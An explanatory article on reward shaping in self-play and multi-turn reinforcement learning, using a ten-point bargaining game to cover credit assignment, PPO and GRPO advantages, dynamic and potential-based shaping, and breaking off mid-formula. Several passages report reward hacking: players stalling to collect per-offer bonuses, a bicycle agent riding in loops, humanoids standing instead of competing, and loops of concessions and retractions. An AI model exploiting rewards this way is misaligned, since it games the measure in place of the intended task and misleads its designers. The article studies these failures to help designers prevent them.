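# Changing the reward over turns and rounds of self-play: reward shaping in games and conversations, and how learners exploit it

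## Self-play, rewards and turns

Self-play trains an artificial player by having it play against, or talk with, copies of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions instead of from examples of correct answers. Researchers used self-play to train the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the 1990s and later the Go program AlphaGo. More recently they have applied it to large language models, which play word games, negotiate or debate with copies of themselves.

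In most such games the player receives its reward once, when the game ends. In a long game, that single reward gives little guidance about the moves that led to it. Designers therefore often add rewards during the game, move the final reward to earlier points, or change the reward rule as training goes on. These changes can speed up learning, but they can also change what the player learns. Sometimes the player finds a way to collect the added reward without playing well.

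### The ten-point game

This section introduces its terms with a small bargaining game in which two copies of one language model, A and B, have 10 points to divide. They alternate for at most six turns, and A goes first. A turn is one player's complete move or utterance. In this game, it is a message that either proposes a split in whole points or accepts the other player's latest proposal. Acceptance ends the game, and each player receives its agreed share. If neither player has accepted by the end of turn 6, both receive zero.

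The state is the situation in which a player must act. In this game it consists of the conversation so far and the number of turns left, for example "A asked for 7 on turn 3, and three turns remain". An action is what the player does in that state, such as countering with an even split. A policy is the rule for choosing actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines it as a function that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, B's policy might accept a request for 7 one time in five and make a counter-offer otherwise. For a language model, the policy is the model with its current parameters.

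An episode is one complete game, from A's opening offer to an acceptance or the end of turn 6. A rollout is an episode that the copies play to produce training data. Each training round consists of playing a batch of rollouts and updating the model on them.

Reward is the number a player receives after an action: 6 for A when B accepts a 6–4 split, and 0 on every turn before that. Reward that arrives only when the game ends is terminal reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given turn to the end of the episode, and training tries to make the expected return large. Designers often discount this sum. They choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that arrives k turns later by γᵏ, so that the return from turn t is

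G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Suppose A proposes 6–4 on turn 3 and B accepts on turn 4. From turn 1 onward, A's rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 6. A's return is 6 without discounting (γ = 1) and 0.9³ × 6, or about 4.37, with γ = 0.9. An even split that B accepts on turn 2 gives A 5 without discounting and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 with it. So the discount factor, a routine setting, changes which behaviour training favours, from holding out for the sixth point when γ is 1 to settling early when γ is 0.9.

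*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) introduced the published task closest to the ten-point game, a negotiation, along with 5,808 dialogues between people. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a version in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the objects and can score at most 10, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The ten-point game has no private values, so neither player has payoffs to hide and every agreement divides the same total.

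### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, such as chess scored +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever they do. The ten-point game is not zero-sum, because an agreement yields 10 points between the two players and a breakdown yields none. Liao and colleagues showed that a small change to the reward can turn one type of game into the other. They gave each player a reward of X + λY, where X is its own score, Y is the other player's score, and λ is a number between −1 and 1. In the ten-point game, λ = 1 would make every agreement worth 10 to both players and leave nothing to bargain over. With λ = −1, a 6–4 split would give A +2 and B −2, so B would do better to refuse and get 0.

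A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. It need not be good for anyone. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two prisoners must each confess or lie. If both lie, they serve 2 years each, and if both confess, they serve 7 years each. If only one confesses, he serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both serve 7 years. The problem in the ten-point game is that there are too many equilibria. If A will take no less than 6 and B no less than 4, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, but the same is true of 5 and 5, or of 8 and 2. A designer who knows only that two copies have reached an equilibrium can therefore infer little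 about which split they will settle on.

Self-play provably finds optimal policies in certain two-player zero-sum games, given a large enough model and enough computation. Liao and colleagues point out that no such guarantee covers games with a cooperative element, but they found that self-play helped more in the cooperative versions of their game than in the zero-sum version. Over ten rounds of self-play, the average score of GPT-3.5 (an OpenAI model) rose from 0.4 to as much as 5.8 when each player received its own points, and from 0.7 to 12.1 when both received the sum. In the zero-sum version, the model got better at reaching agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4. These results come from one model and one game, but they suggest that the proofs are a poor guide to where self-play will help a language model.

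### One result for many turns

If a ten-point game ends in breakdown, the reward is zero whether the fault lies in A's opening demand for 9, B's rude answer, A's refusal to move on turn 5, or B's rejection of a poor but acceptable last offer. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier turns deserve credit or blame for a result. In principle, a learner can solve it by playing many games, since a bad opening will lead to worse endings on average. But every other turn also varies from game to game, which makes the effect of the opening harder to isolate.

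Six turns is short compared with tasks such as web browsing and software repair, which take 10 to more than 100 turns according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models. The survey cites one set-up in which episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). When one score covers a whole episode, a wrong step on turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), terminal reward can give too much credit to the last step or too little to the decisions in the middle that mattered. Most recent work responds by adding information, such as a separate score for each turn, though *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) disputes the premise that more precise credit is what training lacks.

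Learning is also difficult at the start of training because the final reward is nearly always zero. Before any self-play training, the GPT-3.5 model of Liao and colleagues reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games. Their method trains the model only on dialogues with above-average scores, so it needs some successes. Preliminary runs with two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, produced too few non-zero scores for even the first round to help. This is perhaps the simplest practical reason to give some reward before the end of the game.

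In self-play, the opponent also changes while the player is learning. A demand for 7 that B accepted in one training round may fail a few rounds later because B's policy has changed too. Zhang and colleagues note that in multi-player learning generally, the environment seems to change from each learner's point of view. Evidence about which turns were good therefore goes out of date.

### From a result to an update

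Reinforcement learning of language models relies heavily on policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's parameters so that actions that turned out well become more probable. The model first plays a batch of rollouts. For each action the algorithm then estimates an advantage: how much better the action did than expected from its state. A positive advantage raises the probability of that action in that state, a negative one lowers it, and the size of the advantage sets the size of the push. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the direction of the update as

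ĝ = average over the batch of [ ∇θ log πθ(a_t | s_t) · Â_t ]

Here πθ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ takes action a_t in state s_t, ∇θ gives the direction to move the parameters to raise the logarithm of this probability, and Â_t is the estimated advantage.

The exact advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), the expected return after action a in state s minus the expected return from s under the current policy. Scores in the ten-point game are never negative, so an update that used raw points would reinforce even a 1-point deal, though more weakly than an 8-point deal. Using the advantage instead makes the 1-point deal less likely if the expected return from the state is 5, because its advantage is then −4.

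Nobody knows V exactly, so an algorithm has to estimate it or find a substitute. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, usually trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the return from each state. It compares successive predictions,

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

and builds the advantage from δ_t and the differences that follow it. Suppose the predicted return for A is 5 before its message on turn 3 and 3 by its next turn. With γ = 1 and no reward in between, δ is −2, and the message on turn 3 takes some blame well before the game is over. This is only as good as the predictions. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. With a typical setting, once an action's probability has changed by 20% in the direction its advantage favours, the training objective offers nothing for moving it further. On seven simulated robotics tasks,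 scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, this limit gave an average of 0.82, against −0.39 without it.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does away with the value function. In PPO that function is typically a second network about as large as the language model, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward. GRPO instead samples several outputs from the same prompt, 64 per question in the original work, and scores each against the others:

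Â_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

This is group normalisation. If four rollouts of the ten-point game give A 6, 6, 4 and 0 points, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is about 2.45, so the advantages are +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. Every token that A wrote in the failed game receives −1.63, whether it belongs to a sensible opening offer or to the final refusal. GRPO in this form does not address the credit-assignment problem.

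The division also makes advantages larger when the rewards in a group are close together, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts among the method's biases. If four rollouts receive rewards of 5, 5, 5 and 6, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73, more than double the advantage for a reward of 6 in the first group.

Self-play needs one further adjustment because the same parameters learn from both roles. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both roles in tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a simple negotiation, treating each complete reply as one action and giving a reward only at the end of the game. They kept a separate running average of results for each role in each game and subtracted it from the result. If A, the first mover in the ten-point game, averages 6 and B averages 4, an even split counts as −1 for A and +1 for B.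 Without the separate averages, their models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

### The reward and the aim

The task reward defines what the designer counts as success, which in the ten-point game is the points each player holds at the end. A shaping term is extra reward that the designer adds to guide learning. For example, it could give a player one point for every offer it makes, to keep the negotiation going. A more careful designer would use a potential function, which assigns a score to each state, and use the changes in that score as the extra reward. The designer's actual aim is different from both, perhaps a model that negotiates well with people it has never met, and nothing in the training code measures that directly.

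The one-point bonus per offer rewards both players for stalling. If B accepts an even split on turn 2, A has made one offer and collects 6 points in total, while B collects 5. If the two trade offers until turn 5 and B accepts the same split on turn 6, A has made three offers and collects 8, while B has made two and collects 7. The task reward is 5 points each in both cases.

Reward hacking means getting more reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. Formal definitions compare policies under two reward functions, but this informal definition is enough here. The designer meant the bonus to track progress towards a deal, but the stalling pair earns more of it by making slower progress.

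The task reward can also diverge from the aim. In self-play, two copies of one model could earn full points by learning to settle instantly with a phrase that no outsider would understand. Liao and colleagues measured a milder gap in the version where each player received its own points. After ten rounds, their models reached agreement in 96.4% of games with themselves and 76.5% of games with people. This hardly counts as hacking, since agreement with people had risen from 13.3% and people's own mistakes caused some of the remaining failures.

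## Ways a reward can change over a game and over training

In the ten-point game, the bonus for each offer is always one point, regardless of the turn or training round. Designers often want a more flexible reward, which they call a dynamic reward. The term covers three different arrangements.

The reward may depend on the turn within a game. If an agreement loses a tenth of its value with every turn, the same split earns a smaller reward on turn 6 than on turn 2, in every training round. The reward may instead follow a fixed schedule over training rounds. A designer could give a one-point bonus in round 1 and lower it by a tenth of a point each round until it reaches zero in round 11, whatever the players do. Or the reward may depend on how the learner plays. A program could halve the bonus whenever the average game in the previous round lasted more than four turns.

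A designer can write out a timetable of reward changes and check it before training starts. The designer cannot do this when the reward responds to the learner, because the learner's behaviour affects its future reward. Two runs that begin with the same model but different random seeds may train on different rewards.

### A fixed rule can pay changing amounts

Suppose the designer gives a player half a point for each point that its message cuts from the gap between the two latest proposals. A asks for 8 on turn 1, and B offers A 3 on turn 2, which leaves a gap of 5. A then asks for 7, which narrows the gap to 4 and earns A 0.5. B replies by offering A 5, which narrows it to 2 and earns B 1. The rewards differ because the positions differ, but the rate is half a point throughout. Cutting the rate to a fifth of a point after round 10 would revise the rule.

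Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction formally. He writes the reward after the k-th update as

R′_k(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F_{θ_k}(s, a, s′), with θ_{k+1} = U(θ_k, I_{k+1})

Here R is the task reward, F is the shaping term, and s and s′ are the states before and after action a. The settings of the shaping term are θ, and U is the procedure that updates them using I, the information available by then. The rule changes only if θ changes. In the example above, θ is the rate of half a point, while the gap is part of the state. Bahrpeyma therefore classes several methods that look dynamic as static, such as a bonus that depends on the current step of a plan. A reward that shrinks with each turn is also static in the ten-point game, because the state includes the number of turns left.

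A recorded game can be scored with the reward code from round 1 and again with the code from round 50. If any turn receives a different reward, the rule has changed. Results about fixed rewards apply to a fixed rule, provided that the state includes everything the rule uses, but a revised rule needs a separate argument, such as the one for time-dependent potentials.

Bahrpeyma defines dynamic shaping as shaping that is revised in response to information acquired after training begins. He also includes a bonus that fades on a schedule, which fits this definition only if the number of updates so far counts as information, as it does in his formal definition.

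### Four things to do with the task reward

Methods also differ in what they do to the task reward itself. Bahrpeyma sorts them into four classes on this basis and presents the classes as his own, not as standard terms in the field.

| Class | What happens to the task reward | Example in the ten-point game |
|---|---|---|
| C1, adding | It stays, with a changing shaping term on top | Each player receives its points plus a bonus per offer that shrinks every round |
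| C2, replacing | A substitute takes its place and changes during training | A model trained on people's ratings scores each negotiation, and the designer retrains it between rounds |
| C3, redistributing | The same total arrives at different times | A's 6 points arrive as 1 on turn 1, 2 on turn 3 and 3 on turn 5 |
| C4, leaving it alone | It stays as it is while something else changes | Points count as before, but the opponents get harder as the player improves |

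The example for C2 is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model of people's preferences supplies the reward. C3 also includes relabelling, where the designer scores a failed attempt as though the outcome it reached had been the goal. Relabelling changes the total. SPIRAL's separate averages for each role belong in C4 because they change the advantage but not the reward.

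The theorems on policy invariance apply directly only to C1, because they compare the best strategies under the task reward R with those under R plus a shaping term. In C2 the learner no longer receives R. The border between the two classes is less firm than the table suggests, since any substitute reward R′ equals R + (R′ − R) and a designer can therefore always describe a replacement as an addition. In practice, the classes differ in whether the task reward remains available as the standard for judging the result.

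### Paying less for later turns

In the ten-point game, a turn discount of 0.9 can multiply each player's points by 0.9 for every turn played, including the first. A then compares an offer of 5 points that B would accept on turn 2 with a demand for 7 that B would accept on turn 6:

5 × 0.9² = 4.05

7 × 0.9⁶ = 3.72

As with the discount factor γ, settling early now beats holding out, but this depends on the size of the discount. The two deals are worth the same when the discount is about 0.92, and at 0.95 the later deal is worth more again, at 5.15 against 4.51. Even at 0.9, a share of 8 on turn 6 would be worth 4.25, which is enough to justify waiting.

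The discount is appropriate if the designer wants quick agreement, but if success means points at the end, it has changed which strategy is best. It also lowers the players' combined reward, since their 10 points are worth 8.1 after a deal on turn 2 and only 5.3 after a deal on turn 6.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, used a steeper discount of this kind, though not in self-play. A single model answers a mathematics question, receives only a message such as "try again" if it is wrong, and continues until it succeeds or runs out of turns. They had noticed that, on about 70% of the questions it failed, a model trained on single answers gave the same wrong answer five times.

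Liu and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding a first correct answer on turn n. The constant schedule gives 1 on any turn. The linear one gives 1 − 0.2(n − 1), which falls from 1 on the first turn to 0.2 on the fifth. The exponential one gives 0.5ⁿ, which falls from 0.5 to about 0.03 over the same turns. All three led to similar success rates, but the exponential schedule reduced the average number of actions per episode by roughly 10%. Liu and colleagues suggest that it encourages the model to think more carefully before it answers. The action counts are consistent with this, but they don't measure how carefully the model thinks.

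The study's larger improvement, up to 14% in success within five turns, came from training over several turns instead of one, not from the decay. Liu and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for repeated answers, λ(1 − E/T), where E is the number of different answers in T turns and λ sets the size of the penalty. A model that gives two different answers in five turns loses 0.6λ. The share of answers that were not repeats rose from 80% to over 90% during training.

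They set the learning algorithm's discount factor to 1 and put the decay into the reward. This matters for a language model because a per-token discount penalizes long messages, while a per-turn decay does not.

OpenAI Five, an older system, used a time-dependent reward for a different purpose. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes this program, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In each game, two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight for about 45 minutes, and the program makes about 20,000 decisions for each hero. It learned mostly by playing against its current self, but played a fifth of its games against older versions. Winning earned a reward of 5, and the designers added smaller rewards for events that players generally consider good, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold gained.

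Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so the later stages produce far more of these smaller rewards. Berner and colleagues were concerned that the learner would concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening. They therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. A gain of 100 gold adds 0.6 to the reward at the start of the game, 0.22 after 20 minutes and 0.06 after 45 minutes. Because the result of the game is exempt, this factor does not make a late win worth less than an early one. The equivalent in the ten-point game would be to shrink the bonus per offer from turn to turn while leaving the agreed points alone.

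The reasoning is sound within its limits, but it is not backed by measurements. Berner and colleagues say that because each experiment was costly, they settled many details, including some large ones, without full comparisons.

### Fading one reward out and another in

The best-known schedule for changing the reward in competitive self-play comes from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, by Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017). They trained simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies to play physical games against each other. In their version of sumo, a player wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring. The winner receives +1,000 and the loser −1,000, and both players receive −1,000 for a draw. An untrained humanoid cannot stand, so it has almost no chance of winning by accident and learning from the result.

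They therefore began with an exploration reward at every step. In humanoid sumo it gives 5 points for being upright and takes 5 away otherwise, with deductions for effort, impacts and distance from the centre of the ring. The combined reward at step t is

r_t = α s_t + (1 − α) · 1[t = T] · R

where s_t is the exploration reward, R is the result of the contest, and 1[t = T] equals 1 on the final step T and 0 before it. The formula contains two clocks, since t counts steps within a game while α changes only as training proceeds. When α is 0.5, each step pays half its exploration reward and a win pays 500. In most of the games α fell in a straight line to 0 over 500 training rounds, and in a penalty shoot-out it took 1,000. Players typically spent only 10–15% of training with any exploration reward. While α is high the contest hardly counts, so the method begins close to replacing the task reward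 and ends with the task reward alone.

To test the fade, Bansal and colleagues trained other players that received the full exploration reward plus the contest reward throughout. They played the two kinds against each other over 800 games at several points in training, in sumo and in the shoot-out, and the players trained with the fade won clearly more often. The other players' behaviour suggests why. In sumo they learned to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. In the shoot-out the goalkeeper learned to stay on its feet without defending, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. This is unsurprising given the size of the rewards. A humanoid earns 5 points for each step it stands, so standing for 200 steps earns 1,000 before deductions and discounting, as much as for winning.

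This is good evidence for removing the exploration reward at some stage. It is weaker evidence for the particular timetable, because the experiment compared it with a reward that never faded, not with an abrupt switch or a slower decline. Bansal and colleagues also report that players given no exploration reward failed to learn, because they could not find the contest reward by themselves.

Their results also show that a player's performance can depend heavily on training choices other than the reward. In humanoid sumo, they varied how far back in training the opponents were drawn from. A player trained only against the latest version of its opponent won 25% of its games on average against players trained with other choices, while one whose opponents came from the more recent half of the training history won 63%.

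*CompetEvo* (2024), a later study of two-player fighting in simulation, kept the straight-line fade in almost the same form. It sets the reward in generation t to κR_d + (1 − κ)R_s, where R_d is the frequent reward for basic skills, R_s is the reward for the fight, and κ falls from 1 to 0 by a generation chosen in advance.

OpenAI Five had a timetable too, but it moved reward between players. If only the hero who destroys a tower receives the reward for it, teammates who made the attack possible learn nothing from it. If all five share every reward equally, each hero's reward depends mostly on what the other four did. Berner and colleagues set the balance with a number τ between 0 and 1, which they called team spirit:

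r_i = (1 − τ) ρ_i + τ ρ̄

Hero i earns ρ_i by its own actions, the team's average is ρ̄, and the hero receives r_i. If one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 0.8, the first hero receives 0.36 and each teammate receives 0.16. When τ reaches 1, everyone receives 0.2.

The designers wanted heroes to act for the team, which corresponds to τ = 1. They started at 0.3 because they found that a low value made early updates less noisy and gave each hero clearer feedback on its own fighting. In the original ten-month run, they adjusted τ and other settings when progress levelled off, so the change was partly a response to the learner. In a second run, Rerun, they followed a simpler schedule planned in advance and began raising τ from 0.3 to 0.8 on day 13. The same change of weight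 can therefore belong to either category, depending on who or what decides when it happens. Rerun matched the original's skill before the planned rise to 1.0, so heroes did not need to share rewards fully to reach that level.

In a small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues dropped the smaller rewards, rewarding the learner only for the result of the game, and lengthened the period over which it took future rewards into account from 180 seconds to an hour. It learned far more slowly than with the full reward but, somewhat to their surprise, reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program scores about 105 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. It played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. The experiment removed all the smaller rewards at once, so it suggests that together they save computation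 but cannot show how much the time factor or team spirit contributed.

### A second learner that sets the reward

A responsive reward needs a person or another learning program to decide on its revisions. A person might raise a penalty after noticing an exploit. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2022) uses a learning program instead, in a method called ROSA that trains two agents at once. The Controller acts in the task, and the Shaper watches it and decides when to add reward.

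In each state the Shaper first decides whether to switch its extra reward on. If it does, it chooses a number b_t, and the Controller receives

R(s_t, a_t) + b_t − b_{t−1}/γ

While the switch is off, the Controller receives only the task reward R. The last term cancels each of the Shaper's rewards on the following step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the Shaper chooses 1 on one step and 0 on the next. The Controller gains 1 and then loses 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Discounted by one step, that loss is worth exactly 1, so it cancels the gain. The Shaper's numbers must also be zero at each switching point, which ensures that every reward it adds is cancelled. Mguni and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that the Controller's best strategy stays the same whatever the Shaper does.

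The Shaper's reward is the Controller's total reward, minus a fixed penalty each time the Shaper switches the extra reward on, plus a bonus when the Controller reaches states it has rarely visited. Since the extra rewards cancel out over time, the Shaper can gain from them only by leading the Controller to more task reward or to rarely visited states. The penalty discourages the Shaper from intervening where that would make little difference.

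In one test, a maze had a nearby exit worth 0.5 and a more distant one worth 1. The Shaper learned to add reward along the path to the better exit, and the Controller went to the nearer one less often. A second maze had a large area with nothing of value. A standard method that rewards novelty drew its agent into that area, while ROSA learned to ignore it. Among four harder tasks with infrequent rewards, ROSA clearly beat the best competing method on a pole-balancing task and the video game Gravitar, and roughly matched it on Solaris and Super Mario.

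Mguni and colleagues also prove that, after some finite number of updates, the Controller does at least as well with the Shaper as without it. The proof sets no limit on that number, so the Shaper could still slow learning or hurt performance at first. The proof also assumes a single Controller in a task with fixed rules, so it does not cover self-play in the ten-point game, where the opposing copy of the model changes its strategy at the same time.

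In a simple grid task, ROSA worked well only when the penalty for switching on the extra reward was between about 0.01 and 0.1. Mguni and colleagues say that designers need to tune this penalty for each new environment.

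## Shaping that leaves the best strategy unchanged

The cancellation that ROSA relies on goes back to a theorem from 1999, which a failure the year before had prompted.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance on a bicycle and then ride to a goal, with extra reward for progress towards the goal. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recount in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the program learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly.

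Part of any loop leads towards the goal. Suppose a rider earns 1 for every metre it moves towards the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A loop that takes it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10, and the rider can repeat it for as long as the episode lasts. If the designer also subtracted 1 for every metre the rider moved away, the loop would earn nothing.

### Rewards that cancel

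Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to make such a charge in any task. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which can be any bounded score for the states, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′. The best policies are then exactly the same as under the task reward alone. This property is called policy invariance, and it holds however poor the potential is. A designer who gives high potentials to hopeless positions may slow learning down but does not change which policy is best.

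The proof rests on adding up the shaping terms along a game. If the game passes through states s_0, s_1, …, s_T, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^{T−1}[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s_1), and the second, multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s_1), so the two cancel. Every other potential except the first and last cancels the same way. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains. The player had no influence over s_0, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. In a task that never ends, the last term approaches zero because γ is below 1.

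The same sum can start from any later state s. It gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q is the value of action a under the best policy without shaping and Q′ is its value with shaping. All actions available in s lose the same Φ(s), so the best one remains the best.

Single steps around a cycle can earn a positive shaping reward, so Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that cycles earn none. The theorem implies only that no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping.

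Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that for any shaping term of another form, there is some task in which adding it makes a worse policy the best one. Without further assumptions about the task, a designer can't rule this out, though it may not happen in the designer's own task.

In the ten-point game, a bonus of 1 point for any agreement can change A's best move, depending on the opponent. On turn 5, A can accept an offer of 5, which is worth 5 points without the bonus and 6 with it, or make a last demand for 7. If B would accept the demand 90% of the time, demanding 7 is worth 6.3 points on average without the bonus and 7.2 with it, so it is the better choice either way. If B would accept 73% of the time, demanding 7 is worth 5.11 without the bonus and 5.84 with it, so the bonus makes accepting the better choice. In self-play the opponent changes from round to round, so a designer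 cannot safely rely on having checked such a bonus once.

For a single known task, some reward changes that are not potential-based also leave the best strategy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that every non-trivial environment has shaping terms that preserve the best policies but are not differences of potentials.

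### A potential for the ten-point game

Suppose the designer wants to reward A for bringing the two sides closer together. The potential is 6 minus the gap between the latest proposals, or 0 if either player has yet to make a proposal or the game is over. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), and B's policy is fixed for now, because two learning players raise a separate question about equilibria. A's shaping term is the change in potential from one of its turns to the next.

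| A's turn | Position | Potential | Shaping term for A's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No proposals yet | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | A has asked for 8, B has offered it 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 5 | A has asked for 7, B has offered it 5 | 4 | −4 |
| End | A has accepted 5 | 0 | none |

The terms add up to zero, and A keeps its 5 points. If A had demanded 7 again on turn 5 and B had refused, the terms would still have added up to zero, and A would have ended with no points. The shaping term gives A an early signal that the talks are going well, but A gets no net reward from it if the talks then fail.

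Several small changes to the rule would break this. A designer might dislike the −4 on the move that closes the deal and decide to reward increases in the potential but ignore decreases. In a 20-turn version of the game, A could then go in a loop, as the bicycle did, by asking for 8, dropping to 6, going back to 8 and so on, while B keeps offering 4. Each concession raises the potential from 2 to 4 and earns 2 points, and each retraction loses nothing. With the 2 points for the opening exchange and four rewarded concessions, A collects 10 points without a deal, as much as the players have to divide.

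Setting the potential to 0 at the end is just as important. Suppose the program does this after an agreement but not when time runs out. If B's last offer to A is 4 and A insists on 5 until the game ends, the gap is 1 and the final potential is 5. A's shaping terms then add up to 5, so A gets more reward from letting the talks fail just short of a deal than from accepting 4.

Grześ showed in 2017 that a learner can converge to a different solution when final states have the wrong potential. Strictly, the discounted final potential only has to be the same whatever the player does. In an undiscounted game, a final potential of 5 after every possible ending would be harmless. With γ = 0.9, it would add 4.05 to a game that ends after two steps and 2.66 to one that ends after six, which favours short games. A final potential of zero works with or without discounting. Bahrpeyma adds that designers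 must set it to zero explicitly when a program learns the potential, because the learning process does not guarantee it.

The discount factor in the shaping term must also match the learner's own, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) specifies. If the designer used 0.9 in the formula while the learner used 1, the terms in the table would become +1.8, +1.6 and −4. They add up to −0.6, a penalty of a tenth of the combined potentials on turns 3 and 5, so A would lose reward for every turn it spent in a promising position.

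### When the potential changes

So far the potential has been fixed. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time, with the shaping term

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s)

Here the learner leaves state s at time t and arrives at s′ at time t+1. The terms still cancel if the same potential is used on arriving at a state and on leaving it.

Suppose the designer doubles all the potentials just as A reaches turn 3. The potential of the position there rises from 2 to 4, and that of the position on turn 5 becomes 8. If the program uses the new values for both arrival and departure, A receives +4, +4 and −8, which still sum to zero. If it adds the old value on arrival and subtracts the new one on departure, A receives +2, +4 and −8 and loses 2 overall. The loss would be smaller in a position with a lower potential, so A could gain by choosing moves that lead to such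 positions when a revision is due.

A designer who revises the potential only between training rounds avoids this, because each game then uses a single version and the original theorem applies to it. The problem can come back if the learner trains repeatedly on stored steps from old games. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the program recomputes the potential of the state a step arrives at but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the potentials no longer cancel as they should. If it recomputes both from the current potential, the shaping term is fixed and valid, but only until the next revision. The learner then faces a series of different problems, and the theorem does not cover how well it handles them.

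### A potential that depends on the learner

Researchers disagree about how broadly the 2012 result applies. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, show pairs of images from a robot's attempts at a task to a model that handles images and text, and ask it which image is closer to the goal. They train a second model to learn a potential from the answers, and retrain it as new images come in. Citing Devlin and Kudenko, they state that policy invariance "still holds" when the potential changes over time, and that they can therefore keep improving the potential throughout training.

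Bahrpeyma accepts this for a potential that changes on a fixed schedule, because time can be treated as part of the state. He says it does not follow for a potential that depends on the learner's value estimates, stored experience or current policy. The state would then have to include those too, and a theorem about the best policy in that much larger process is a different claim from one about the original task.

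Neither side disputes that the potentials cancel, wherever they come from. The difficulty is that the learner's stored estimates may reflect different potentials. Suppose a learner keeps one estimate for each action in each state, and in some position accepting is worth 5 and countering is worth 4. It last updated its estimate for accepting when the position had a potential of 3, and its estimate for countering when the potential was 1. Shaping subtracts the potential from each value, so the two estimates are 2 and 3, and the learner counters. If the potential settles down and the learner keeps trying both actions, the error will disappear. But if the potential is calculated from the estimates, we need a proof that it settles.

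In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning any advice into a potential that the program learned during training and that depended on both the state and the action. They claimed that this would leave the best strategy unchanged as long as the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. The shaped values differ from the true ones by the current potential, not the initial one. Because the current potential varies between actions, it can change their ranking.

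They confirmed this in a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The learner never settled on the shortest route, even when it explored much more. Behboudian and colleagues repaired the method by adding the current potential back whenever the learner chose an action. The repaired learner found the shortest route despite the bad advice, but with good advice it learned more slowly than a learner given no advice.

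*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* is a good test of the disagreement because its potential comes directly from the learner's estimates. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set the potential after the n-th update to

Φ_n(s) = η · max_a Q_n(s, a)

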